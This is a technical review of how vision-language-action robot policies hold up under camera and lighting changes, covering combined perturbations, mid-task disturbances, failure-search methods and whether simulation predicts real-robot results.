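The lighting scores from MetaFine, *RoboPRO* and *THE COLOSSEUM* each combine several effects, so they can't show whether glare or faint shadows cause failures.

*RoboLab* comes closest to separating the effects, because Yang and colleagues report overexposure and strong shadows as separate conditions. π0.5 appears to have succeeded in all 10 rollouts of each. That is encouraging, but the task, picking up a banana, doesn't require much surface detail or close attention to shadows. The results also don't include how much of the banana or bowl was overexposed, so the overexposure may have mostly affected the background and left both objects easy to see.

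Fei and colleagues vary specular strength and shadows separately when they build their tasks, so separate scores for those tasks would show the effect of highlights. But their shadow setting only switches shadows on or off, so it tests whether a policy needs shadows, not whether it can cope with faint ones. Factor World produces faint shadows, but its lighting score averages them with strong shadows and brightness changes.

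A clean test of faint shadows would keep the lit table equally bright while shifting light from the lamp to the surroundings. Any difference in success would then come from the shadows and the shading on objects, not overall exposure.

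## What happens when several changes come together or arrive during a task?

Two changes together usually do more harm than either does alone, but results from the main suites seem to differ on how much more. In Factor World, Xie and colleagues found that most pairs of changes were about as hard as the harder change by itself. When Pumacay and colleagues applied every change in their suite at once, success fell by at least 75%. Fei and colleagues report that policies do worse under pairs of changes than they would if the two changes acted independently. These results differ partly because each team compared the combined changes with something different.

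### Three yardsticks

Xie and colleagues compared success under both changes, s_AB, with success under the harder change alone:

(s_AB − min(s_A, s_B)) / min(s_A, s_B).

A score of zero means that adding the milder change made no difference. Of the 21 pairs tested, 16 scored within 6% of zero. New lighting and extra objects together were easier than the harder of the two alone. Tests on a real robot showed a similar pattern. A new table texture alone cut the success rate to 52.8%. Adding a new background brought the rate to 55.6%, and adding new objects instead brought it to 50.0%. These percentages are consistent with 36 attempts per condition, in which case each combination differs from the texture alone by one success.

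Pumacay and colleagues compared success rates with all changes applied at once and with none. PerAct's success rate fell from 34.5% to 6.4%, a relative drop of 81%. Many small losses can add up to a large drop in this comparison, even if the changes don't make one another worse.

Independence gives a way to check for that. If a camera change preserves a share s_C/s₀ of the nominal successes s₀, and a lighting change preserves a share s_L/s₀, then two independent changes together preserve the product of those shares. The predicted success rate is

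s₀ × (s_C/s₀) × (s_L/s₀) = s_C × s_L / s₀.

The same calculation with PerAct's results for the seven changes that apply to all 20 tasks predicts a success rate of about 10%. This estimate is rough because the errors in eight measured rates multiply, and it leaves out changes such as object size and mass. But it is close enough to 6.4% that the collapse can be explained without any special interaction between the changes. PerAct's worst result under any one of the seven was 23.2%, well above 6.4%, so Xie and colleagues' result for pairs doesn't extend to many changes at once.

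Fei and colleagues use independence itself as the yardstick, although their formula looks different. Let s₀₀ be success with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ success with one of them, s₁₁ success with both, and S the sum of all four. With equal numbers of rollouts in each condition, s₁₁/S is the share of all successes that occurred under both changes. Their "compositionality gap" is

Δ = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S].

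Putting everything over S² gives the numerator s₁₁(s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁) − (s₁₀ + s₁₁)(s₀₁ + s₁₁). Most of its terms cancel, leaving

Δ = (s₁₁ × s₀₀ − s₁₀ × s₀₁) / S².

The gap is therefore zero exactly when joint success times nominal success equals the product of the two single-change success rates, which is the independence formula. A negative gap means that the policy succeeds less often under both changes than it would if their effects were independent.

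OpenVLA-OFT's main results show how much the two measures differ. It scored 97.1% with no change, 59.7% with a moved camera and 85.8% with altered light. If the two effects were independent, the predicted score with both changes would be 59.7 × 85.8 / 97.1, or about 52.8%, which is 12% below the score with the camera change alone. A pair with this score would have a gap of zero by Fei and colleagues' measure but would fall outside Xie and colleagues' 6% band.

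If two changes act independently, their Factor World score would equal minus the share of successes that the milder change removes. Any pair whose milder change removes less than 6% of successes would therefore fall inside the band even if the two effects did not overlap.

### The measured pairs

Fei and colleagues also tested camera and lighting changes together, in a separate experiment with OpenVLA-OFT and 2,000 rollouts per condition. The camera moved only by orbiting the scene. Success was 57.3% with the camera moved, 82.1% with altered lighting and 39.65% with both. The table compares their measurements with the success rates expected if the two effects were independent, calculated from the single-change rates and the 97.1% nominal rate.

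| Pair | Independence predicts | Measured | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and light | 48.4% | 39.7% | 18% |
| Camera and background | 50.6% | 37.7% | 25% |
| Camera and robot's starting pose | 23.1% | 19.1% | 17% |
| Camera and object layout | 42.3% | 36.0% | 15% |
| Camera and image noise | 42.2% | 36.7% | 13% |
| Light and image noise | 60.5% | 54.0% | 11% |
| Light and robot's starting pose | 33.1% | 29.7% | 10% |
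| Light and background | 72.5% | 67.1% | 7% |
| Light and object layout | 60.7% | 57.2% | 6% |

The camera-and-light shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005 in Fei and colleagues' chi-square test). All 15 pairs of changes in the experiment fell short of what independence would predict. The shortfall was not statistically significant for three pairs, which combined lighting with layout, background or the robot's starting pose.

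The mix of tasks can't easily explain the shortfall either. It could if the camera change caused failures on one set of tasks and the lighting change on another, because the policy would then succeed at few tasks under both, even with no interaction within any task. But on the final benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT did best under each change in the same suite, the one about spatial layout, and the suite about object types was among its worst under each. That overlap should make joint success slightly higher than predicted.

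One possible explanation is that new lamps and textures also change the wrist image, which the policy falls back on when the scene camera moves. Image noise fits this explanation less well, because it presumably degrades both images but produced the smallest shortfall among the camera pairs. Repeating the experiment on the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera would test this explanation.

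The disagreement with Factor World narrows but doesn't disappear when the results are compared in the same way. By Xie and colleagues' measure, the camera and lighting changes together score 31% below the camera change alone, and independent effects would account for only about half of that drop. All 15 pairs score 18% to 51% below the harder change alone, so none comes close to the 6% band.

As with lighting alone, the more varied training in Factor World probably explains some of the remaining difference.

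### A change in the middle of a reach

All these tests apply their changes before the robot moves, but *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes the scene during a rollout. A policy runs each of the benchmark's 8,000 cases twice from the same starting state. In the second run, the simulator replays the policy's actions from the first run until the gripper first comes within 18 cm of a chosen object. It then makes one lasting change, and the policy takes over. Since both runs are identical until the change, any difference in outcome comes from it.

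There are eight kinds of change, with 1,000 cases each. One shifts the scene camera's position, yaw and field of view, and another scales the brightness of the lighting. The other six move the target, move its destination, add image noise, recolour the scene, scatter extra objects or insert an obstacle.

Zhang and colleagues took 5,600 of the cases from *LIBERO-Plus* and the rest from LIBERO-PRO, a related suite that tests for memorised behaviour. Many scenes were therefore already unusual before the event, so the measured losses partly reflect combined changes. These unusual scenes also help explain why MolmoAct2, the strongest of the 14 policies, completed only 80.3% of the undisturbed runs.

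The camera shift lowered the 14 policies' success rates by 26 percentage points on average, while the lighting switch lowered them by about 1. When the camera moved, the changes ranged from a 55.9-point loss for X-VLA to a 0.9-point gain for HiMem-WAM, a world action model with a memory of earlier steps. Under the lighting switch, 13 policies stayed within 4 points of their undisturbed rate, while DiT4DiT lost 7.6.

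The lighting result covers only a change in brightness, not new shadows, highlights or colours. There is also no matching run with the altered lighting from the start. The loss could therefore be small because the brightness change was mild or because the robot had already completed much of the task before the change.

For the camera, Zhang and colleagues did run that comparison on three policies:

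| Policy | Camera unmoved | Moved before the start | Moved during the reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three policies did better when the camera moved later, and each difference is larger than chance would easily explain. With a late shift, the policy does part of the task before the camera moves. X-VLA solved 106 cases with no shift and with a late shift but failed them with an early one. In 74 of those early-shift runs, it never got within 18 cm of the object. Tests that move the camera at the start may therefore underestimate how often a policy succeeds when someone bumps the camera during the approach.

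X-VLA also succeeded less often with an early move than a late one at smaller shifts, so its near-zero score doesn't explain the pattern. At a quarter of the full shift, it succeeded in 36.0% of rollouts with an early move and 51.7% with a late one. At half the full shift, the rates were 7.0% and 29.1%.

A policy can still fail after a late change even if it would have succeeded after an early one. In 84 cases across the three policies, the policy succeeded with the camera unmoved and with an early shift but failed with a late shift. One possible cause is that the policies predict several actions at once, so the robot may carry out actions chosen before the camera moved. But in 13 of the 84 cases, no such actions remained in the queue.

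Policies that took new images more often still did worse when the scene changed. Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions four policies carried out between images, using 800 cases that covered all eight kinds of change. In all 18 settings, success was 11 to 23 points lower with a change than without one. X-VLA did much worse overall when it took a new image every 2 actions instead of every 16, and its success after a change fell from 39.2% to 10.8%.

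The results apply only to changes during the approach. Knocking the camera while the robot is carrying an object could have different effects, since the robot no longer needs to find the object.

### Where a long task breaks down

A household task may require several steps, and a final success rate doesn't show which step failed. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked which steps failed in simulated kitchens. They tested NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on four tasks: putting a pan and sponge in the sink to soak, rinsing a sink basin, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. These were the only tasks out of 16 that the policy completed in at least 12 of 20 normal rollouts.

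Each task has two or three milestones, which the simulator checks in order. In the pan task, the milestones are the pan in the sink, the sponge in the sink and the water running. A milestone counts as complete once the policy reaches it, even if the robot later undoes it. The first milestone the policy never reaches marks the stage of failure.

Wang and colleagues applied each change before the rollout began. They cut the light to 80%, 60% or 40% of its normal strength, or rotated the scene view by up to 2°, 6° or 10° without changing the wrist view. The study also tested blurred images and a displaced robot base, for a total of 1,040 rollouts, 80 in each condition. Each altered rollout was paired with a normal one that had the same starting state and random seed. The last column of the table covers only new failures, meaning altered rollouts that failed although the paired normal rollout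 succeeded.

| Condition | Success | New failures | New successes | New failures before the first milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73.8% | – | – | – |
| Light at 80% | 72.5% | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Light at 60% | 76.2% | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Light at 40% | 71.3% | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Camera turned up to 2° | 73.8% | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Camera turned up to 6° | 55.0% | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| Camera turned up to 10° | 60.0% | 18 | 7 | 5 |

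Darkening the kitchen had no clear effect on the success rate. It turned about as many failures into successes as successes into failures. The policy repeats its actions when given the same seed and images, so these reversals come from the darker images rather than from random choices by the policy. Small differences in early movements probably changed the outcomes of rollouts that could have gone either way. The stages at which rollouts failed under dim light are therefore weak evidence of which step needs good lighting.

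The test also covers only darker scenes. Wang and colleagues scaled the ambient and diffuse light by the same factor, which barely changes shadow contrast and creates no glare.

Turning the camera by up to 6° or 10° clearly reduced success. The 10° setting appears less harmful than the 6° one, but by only four rollouts out of 80. Most new failures (17 of 21 at 6° and 13 of 18 at 10°) came after the policy completed at least one milestone. At 6°, most new failures in the pan and basin tasks occurred at the last milestone, which was turning on the water or rinsing the final part of the basin. In the lettuce task, they occurred earlier, at turning on the water or getting the lettuce under it.

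These stages show how far the policy got, but the error that stopped it may have happened earlier. For example, if the policy sets a pan down in the wrong part of the sink, the pan might later block the tap, and the tracker would record a failure to turn on the water.

Wang and colleagues argue that the stage at which rollouts fail can distinguish changes that reduce success equally. Mild blur and the 6° camera turn both reduced success by 18.8 points, but 8 of the 22 new failures under blur (36%) came before the first milestone, compared with 4 of 21 (19%) for the camera turn. Chance could easily produce that difference. The result for heavy blur is much clearer, since all 59 rollouts that had succeeded with sharp images failed before the first milestone.

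## How can the settings that break a policy be found without trying them all?

Trying every combination of camera and lighting settings soon becomes impractical. Five levels each of camera height, sideways offset, rotation, colour temperature and light intensity make 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Testing each combination 10 times takes 31,250 rollouts, and testing each one the 100 times needed for a firm claim about it takes 312,500. A sixth property with five levels would multiply these numbers by five.

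A simulator can handle the smaller total of 31,250 rollouts. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) ran 30,000 simulated pick-and-place attempts in under 14 hours on one graphics card. At that speed, 31,250 rollouts would take about 14 hours and 312,500 would take about six days. A VLA would take longer than Kim's scripted robot because it has to run a large network throughout each rollout. Real robots are much slower. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), each attempt took about a minute, including resetting the scene, so trying each of the 3,125 settings once would take 52 hours.

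### Grids and random samples

A grid tests every combination of a few values of each property, so it misses glare that covers the target only at lamp positions between two grid points.

With random sampling, the number of rollouts needed depends on how common the failures are, and adding more properties doesn't by itself increase it. If a share q of settings always cause failure, the chance that n random settings include at least one of them is

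1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 1% of settings break the policy, testing about 300 random settings gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Running 500 random combinations from the grid, once each, also gives about 100 rollouts at each level of each property, which is enough to estimate the average success rate at each level to within about 10 percentage points.

Random sampling is weaker at identifying rare combinations. Suppose a policy always fails when the camera is at its lowest, the rotation at its largest and the light at its warmest. Only 25 of the 3,125 settings meet all three conditions, so 500 random rollouts would include about four of them. Those four failures would stand out if the policy otherwise always succeeded, but if it also failed 10% of the time elsewhere, they would be hard to spot among about 50 others.

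Kim used a two-stage compromise. The first stage spread samples evenly over each property's range, and the second added 10,000 samples from the ranges where success was between 30% and 70%, to locate the boundary between success and failure. Most of the eight properties were physical, such as friction and mass, and none involved the camera or lighting. A model fitted to the results ranked a random failure as riskier than a random success 75.4% of the time after the first stage and 78.0% after the second, a small gain for so many rollouts. This method would miss the three-way failure above. Success at the lowest camera height would still average 96%, because the other two conditions hold in only 1 in 25 of those settings. The second stage would therefore not concentrate its samples there.

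### Choosing each test from earlier results

Active testing uses the results so far to choose the next setting. To measure how many tests this avoids, Liao and colleagues first tested nearly every setting. They fine-tuned π0 on three tasks and ran it on a real robot with up to 121 object positions, three table heights and three scene camera positions, making 2,331 attempts in total. They could then simulate different ways of choosing tests by looking up the recorded results.

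Their procedure starts with 30 random attempts and fits a model that predicts the policy's score at untested settings. One such model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar settings have similar scores. It takes the correlation between the scores at settings x and x′ to be

exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²),

where i runs over the properties and ℓᵢ is a length that the model learns for each one. A short length means that the score changes quickly as that property changes. The model is least certain about settings far from any it has seen, and the simplest rule is to test the least certain setting next.

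When testing was limited to 100 attempts, active testing typically needed 20 to 40 fewer attempts to match random testing's best accuracy. Liao and colleagues still describe random testing as a strong baseline. Active testing's advantage would probably shrink where success changes abruptly, such as when a small lamp movement shifts a sharp highlight onto the target.

They also found that the effects of different properties roughly add up. If they added up exactly, 21 numbers would describe all 3,125 settings, one baseline and four differences for each of the five properties. Adding the effects is also a fair approximation for the camera and lighting pair that Fei and colleagues tested together. Subtracting both losses from OpenVLA-OFT's nominal success rate predicts 42.3%, closer to the measured 39.7% than the prediction that assumed independence.

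Active testing tries to map the policy's performance across all settings, but other searches look only for the worst ones. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this on LIBERO by varying the position, spread and intensity of a single simulated light. Its search method, CMA-ES, draws 10 settings from a bell-shaped distribution and scores each by how much it changes the policy's actions, with a large bonus if the task fails. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the highest-scoring settings and repeats this for 50 rounds. The table shows average failure rates.

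| Policy | Default light | Random light | Light found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 38% | 63% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 26% | 48% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 12.5% | 34.5% |
| π0.5 | 4% | 5% | 12% |

Random lighting barely affected π0.5, while the search found lighting that tripled its failure rate. Liu and colleagues conclude that random changes are not enough to test robustness. But they compare typical random lighting with the worst lighting the search found among about 500 candidates. A fairer test would compare the search's worst result with the worst of 500 random settings, which would also be worse than average.

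### Which camera positions go with success?

In *RoboLab*, Yang and colleagues ask which camera displacements are most common among successful rollouts. Their method has four steps:

1. Move the cameras by random amounts, run the policy and record whether it succeeds. Each rollout gives a pair θ, which contains the displacement of the scene camera and that of the wrist camera, and an outcome x, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
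2. Train a neural network q(θ | x) that takes an outcome and returns a probability distribution over displacements. Training raises the average of log q(θᵢ | xᵢ), so the network learns to give high probability to the displacements that occurred with each outcome.
3. Correct for uneven sampling by weighting each displacement by p(θ)/p̃(θ), where p is a uniform distribution and p̃ is an estimate of how often the experiment sampled that displacement.
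4. Set x = 1, draw 5,000 displacements from the network and plot them.

The third step matters because small displacements are rare when a camera moves at random in three dimensions. If its positions filled a sphere evenly, only one in eight would lie within half the maximum distance. Without the correction, even a policy unaffected by camera movement would seem to succeed mostly at large displacements.

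The resulting plot shows the posterior distribution, the distribution of displacements given success. Yang and colleagues read a sharp peak near zero as sensitivity to camera movement and a broad curve as robustness. Bayes' rule shows what the curve measures. If s(θ) is the success rate at displacement θ and s̄ is the overall success rate, then

p(θ | success) = s(θ) × p(θ) / s̄.

If displacements are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a uniform prior has p(θ) = 1, so the curve is s(θ)/s̄. This curve has the same shape as the success rate, but dividing by s̄ removes the overall level. The table shows this for four imaginary policies and one camera, with the displacement range split into quarters from smallest to largest.

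| Success rate in each quarter | Overall success rate | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 50% | 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 |
| 16%, 12%, 8%, 4% | 10% | 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 |

On the plot, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time at every displacement looks exactly as robust as one that succeeds 90% of the time. The plot therefore needs the overall success rate beside it. Multiplying the plotted values by that rate gives the success rate at each displacement, but only if the overall rate is also corrected for uneven sampling.

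Drawing 5,000 samples makes the curve smooth but adds no evidence. The wrist-camera curve for π0 is based on two successful rollouts, so it is very weak evidence of which displacements the policy tolerates. With only two displacements to study, plotting success against each one would be simpler and would preserve the overall success rate. The network is more useful when many properties vary at once, including categorical ones such as table material.

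### An agent rewarded for causing failures

Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the agent, to look for failures. The agent learns from rewards which choices work best. In the simpler version, people list possible scene changes. The agent applies them one after another, such as making the table black and then halving the light, and the robot policy attempts the task. The agent receives a positive reward if the policy fails and a negative one if it succeeds. After training, the changes are ranked by the agent's probability of choosing them, which indicates how likely each is to cause failure.

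The second version extends the search to untested changes. The team first collects rollouts under various changes and labels each a success or a failure. One network encodes the camera image, another encodes a short description such as "Change the can color to red", and a further layer combines the results into a list of 512 numbers. Training moves the lists for rollouts with the same outcome closer together and those for rollouts with different outcomes further apart.

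The agent then explores this space without running the robot policy. It picks a point, which counts as a failure if the nearest labelled rollout was a failure. The reward for a failure is smaller if the point is far from any labelled rollout or if the agent has just made the same choice. To assess a new change, the team encodes its image and description and checks how strongly the agent favours that point.

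Sagar and colleagues tested the rankings on 500 pairs of rollouts, each with one success and one failure. Guessing would identify the failure in half of the pairs. The agent averaged 80.7% over three simulated tasks, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, reached 54.3% after seeing five examples. The agent did less well on changes that were not in its training, with accuracies from 61% to 80% on four tasks. If guessing would again score 50%, 61% is only a modest improvement.

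The experiments include lighting changes, but the main list has no camera changes. For the task of lifting a cube, the 21 changes on the list are four lighting conditions and 17 changes to the colours or sizes of the cube, table and robot. In tests on four other combinations of task and policy, the agent correctly ranked green lighting as less likely to cause failure than a red or black table.

A separate test dimmed a red light over five levels while a policy tried to pick up a cube. The policy failed at the two brightest levels and succeeded at the three dimmest. Each dimmer level was further from the brightest one in the 512-dimensional space, and the largest step was between the last failure and the first success. This suggests that the space can order settings by light intensity, but the evidence is a single sweep, and training had already pushed successes and failures apart.

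Sagar and colleagues also used the agent's rankings to choose new training data for the cube-lifting policy:

| Extra training data | Size | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.9% |
| Failures chosen by the agent | 1.29 GB | 92.8% |
| Three other failures | 1.29 GB | 75.4% |
| Six other failures | 2.58 GB | 64.8% |
| All failures | 9.00 GB | 85.5% |

With the same amount of data, training on the failures the agent chose gave a success rate 17 points higher than training on three other failures. But adding six failures lowered success below the starting point, which suggests that the results depend heavily on which failures are used or on chance differences between training runs. Only four of the 21 changes involve lighting, so the gain is weak evidence that the method fixes lighting failures in particular.

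Trying each of the 21 single changes 100 times would take only 2,100 rollouts and would measure the failure rates directly. A learned search is more useful for combinations of changes or for changes without labelled rollouts, but the second version can only extrapolate from its labelled examples. If none of them involves a moved camera, the agent has no direct evidence of how moving the camera affects the policy.

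### Predicting failures from edited images

Red teaming means deliberately looking for weaknesses in one's own system. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an attempt to predict a policy's failures without running it under the new conditions. The method edits images from the start of ordinary rollouts with an image generator, for example to make the lighting blue. The generator produces four versions of each image, and a vision-language model selects the one that best matches the instruction or rejects them all.

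The policy then processes each edited image, and the team reads out the internal list of numbers that the policy uses to represent it. They compare this list with those for ordinary training images. If φ(o) is the list for an edited image and φ(oᵢ) the list for a training image, the distance between them is

1 − φ(o) · φ(oᵢ) / (‖φ(o)‖ × ‖φ(oᵢ)‖).

An image's anomaly score is its average distance to the few nearest training images. The team sets a threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it equals the policy's normal failure rate. Both policies in the study succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions, so about 35% of ordinary images exceed the threshold. If 60 of 100 images edited to show blue light exceed it, the predicted success rate under blue light is 40%.

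Majumdar and colleagues checked their predictions with more than 500 attempts on a real robot. They tested two grasping policies under 12 changes, including red, green and blue lighting. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of the changes was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second, where 1 is a perfect match.

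They describe an error of 19 points as roughly within the noise of measuring success with about 20 attempts per change. That seems too generous for an average over 12 changes. Near 50% success, even a perfect prediction would differ from a 20-attempt measurement by about 9 points on average. The 10-point error is therefore about as low as this experiment could show, while the 19-point error is about twice what noise would explain.

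Using real photographs of the changed scenes gave errors of 20 and 21 points, no better than using edited images. These estimates are noisier because they used only about 20 photographs per change, compared with 100 edited images, but unrealistic editing is probably not the main source of error. A more basic problem is that an unusual image is an imperfect sign of failure. A policy may cope well with a strange-looking table, which would be a false alarm. It may also fail after a camera shift of a few centimetres that leaves the image looking ordinary.

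The team also used the predictions to guide data collection, gathering about an hour of demonstrations for each of the three changes predicted to lower success the most: blue light, a blue table surface and a different table height. After further training, success under these conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold under other lighting and table colours for which the team had collected no new data. The team did not try the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from targeting predicted failures.

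The edits changed the colour of the light but not the shadows. Camera movement would be harder to imitate by editing, because the generator alters the scene and wrist images separately and doesn't keep their geometry consistent. A simulator could avoid both problems by rendering the same starting scene with different lamps or camera positions. The anomaly score could then be used to screen all 3,125 settings with little compute, with full rollouts run only for the most anomalous settings and a random sample of the rest.

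### Impossible settings and repeated failures

Any method that counts failures can mistake an impossible setting for a weakness in the policy, but the consequences differ:

| Method | Effect of impossible settings | Other failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | lower the measured success rate | those between grid points |
| Random sampling | lower the measured success rate | rare combinations |
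| Posterior plot | look like sensitivity to camera movement | a low success rate everywhere |
| Search for the worst setting | attract the search | those far from the first one it finds |
| *RoboMD* agent | earn rewards if labelled as failures | those unlike its labelled examples |
| Anomaly detector | probably look like anomalies | those in ordinary-looking images, or from changes nobody listed |

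A search for the worst setting is the most likely to find uninformative failures, because a setting that puts the object outside the picture gets a perfect score. Limits on the search help. Liu and colleagues exclude complete overexposure and underexposure. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, search for object shapes that cause failure, and one version of their method limits how far the shape can depart from the original. The equivalent for cameras would be to limit displacement and check that the target stays visible.

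A search can also use all its trials finding the same failure in slightly different forms. CMA-ES is prone to this because its distribution narrows around the settings that score best. Sagar and colleagues penalize only consecutive repeats, so an agent could avoid the penalty by alternating between two similar changes.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) addresses both problems in a search over object and camera positions. It groups settings by how the policy represents them internally and keeps an archive of failures from different groups. A new setting earns a reward only if it causes more failures than earlier settings in similar groups, so rediscovering a known failure earns nothing. The search also favours feasible settings near the limit of the policy's abilities. This preference could make it miss solvable settings where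 the policy always fails, which are among the most important to find.

In a large search, some settings will look bad just by chance. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time at all 3,125 settings and each setting gets 10 rollouts, about 40 settings will still have six or fewer successes. A team should therefore rerun the worst settings with new starting states and random seeds, and report only the success rates from those new rollouts.

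## Do failures in simulation predict failures on a real robot?

A simulator could correctly predict how policies rank on a real robot, which kinds of change do the most harm, or how much a particular change will lower a policy's score. Researchers often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others. The evidence is strongest for ranking policies, less consistent for ranking changes, and limited for the size of a drop. It is weakest for lighting, because many real cameras adjust automatically when a room gets darker.

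### Ranking policies

*RoboLab* (Yang et al.) compares its simulated success rates with scores from RoboArena, a network of real-robot test stations that runs blind comparisons between pairs of policies and converts the outcomes into Elo ratings, as in chess. Four policies had both scores, and both benchmarks ranked them in the same order (π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and PaliGemma), giving a rank correlation of 1.00. The linear correlation was 0.68, but Elo ratings and success rates are on different scales, so there is no reason to expect a linear relationship.

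A random ranking of four policies has a 1 in 24 chance of matching a given order. This order also runs from newest to oldest, so ranking the policies by age would have matched RoboArena equally well. The comparison uses overall scores rather than scores under perturbation, and a perturbation can change the order, as moving the wrist camera did in *WARP-VLA*.

Other simulators have also ranked policies or tasks well without getting the success rates right. *GSWorld* (2025) builds its scenes from photographs of the real workspace. Two policies trained only on real data, ACT and π0, averaged 50% and 55% success on the real robot but 41% and 43.5% in simulation. For both policies, the simulated success rate was 6 to 20 percentage points too low on every task. On the real robot, ACT did better than π0 on only one of the four tasks, stacking cans, and it also did better on that task in simulation.

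*ROBOSNAP* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a simulated scene from a single photograph. π0.5 attempted ten tasks both in simulation and on a real robot, and the two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.887. Simulation was therefore a fairly good guide to which tasks were hard, but it overestimated success at closing a laptop, which was 73% in simulation and 50% on the real robot.

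### Ranking kinds of change

The real-robot experiments in Factor World and *ROBOSNAP* rank the changes differently. In Factor World, Xie and colleagues tested two new lighting conditions and two new camera angles, with 12 attempts each, and three new versions of every other change. In *ROBOSNAP*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 30 real demonstrations per task and ran 300 attempts per condition. They turned off the room light, moved the camera to another fixed viewpoint, covered the table with a cloth, or added objects.

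| Change on the real robot | Xie and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 32.7% |
| New background | 88.9% | – |
| Extra or new objects | 80.6% | 29.0% |
| Lighting | 83.3% | 26.3% |
| Table texture | 52.8% | 25.7% |
| Camera | 45.8% | 13.3% |

Of these changes, moving the camera lowered success the most in both studies, and new lighting lowered it only a little. Xie and colleagues' figures correspond to 11 successes in 24 trials with a new camera angle and 20 in 24 with new lighting, a gap that chance would rarely produce. It is less certain that new lighting did any harm, because the 8-point drop in the first study could easily be due to chance and the 6-point drop in the second is uncertain by about 7 points either way.

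Xie and colleagues conclude that the order of difficulty is consistent between simulation and the real robot. Changes to table texture and camera position were harder in both than changes to lighting, backgrounds and extra objects. If the order were random, the same two of the five changes would be hardest in both one time in ten. The order within the easier group differed, however. New backgrounds were the hardest of the three in simulation and the easiest on the robot, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the variety of backgrounds in the real training data.

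The simulated and real results also came from separate experiments. The simulated policies had trained with many camera positions and the real one with a single head angle, and the networks were different too. A better test runs the same policy in both places. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) did this with SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot workspaces. The whole project made more than 1,500 paired evaluations on two robots. It covered the same five kinds of change. In both simulation and reality, camera pose and table texture mattered a lot, while lighting and extra objects mattered little.

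The SIMPLER team then used the simulator to make a prediction and tested it on the real robot. Changing the texture of the simulated robot's arm affected some policies more than others, and the same thing happened when the team wrapped the real arm in gift paper. This is stronger evidence than a match found after both sets of results were known, although arm texture is neither a camera nor a lighting change.

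Real-robot studies differ in which changes they find most harmful, which limits how closely any simulator's ranking can match them. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested VLAs on five real tasks after training them on simulated data. Extra objects on the table did the most harm, though they were among the milder changes in the other studies. Lighting again did the least. The ranking evidently depends on the policy, its training data and the size of the changes tested.

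Strongly coloured light may be an exception to the mild results. Majumdar and colleagues' image-editing method, which ranked changes in roughly the same order as tests on their real robot, placed blue light among the three worst. Dimming the light and turning it blue both count as "lighting" changes, but they are very different tests.

### What the R² values in *THE COLOSSEUM* measure

Pumacay and colleagues used 3D-printed objects to build real versions of four of their simulated tasks: sliding a block, setting up a chess piece, putting a square onto a peg and scooping up a cube with a spatula. They trained one PerAct policy on simulated demonstrations and another on five real demonstrations per task, then tested the first in simulation and the second on a real robot. For every kind of change, they plotted simulated success against real success and calculated R², the share of variation that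 a straight-line fit explains.

R² was between 0.74 and 0.94 for a group of changes that includes lamp colour, and between 0.46 and 0.52 for a group that includes camera pose. R² doesn't measure whether simulation predicts lighting failures better than camera failures.

Each point in these plots is the success rate of one run on one task, so much of the spread comes from some tasks being easier than others. Suppose four tasks have nominal success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% both in simulation and on the real robot. New lamps have no effect in simulation, but they halve every rate on the real robot, to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The points measured under the new lamps still lie on a straight line, so R² is 1 even though the simulation showed no drop. Correlating the drops instead of the success rates would avoid this.

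The camera result also applies only to a camera that has been recalibrated after a move. Pumacay and colleagues recalibrated the real camera after moving it, so PerAct could still convert the depth image into correct positions relative to the robot. They didn't test a camera that someone had bumped without noticing, which is the case that makes most VLAs fail.

A smaller experiment in the same paper compared combinations of changes with realistic scenes such as a workbench and a dining table. Pumacay and colleagues describe a significant correlation and report R² values of 0.75 and 0.83 for two of the three combinations. Their appendix gives 0.01 for the third, new lighting with extra objects. It also lists the success rates behind these figures, with five trials for each side of each comparison. Correlations recalculated from these rates are negative (−0.87, −0.91 and −0.10), but squaring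 them removes the sign and reproduces all three R² values.

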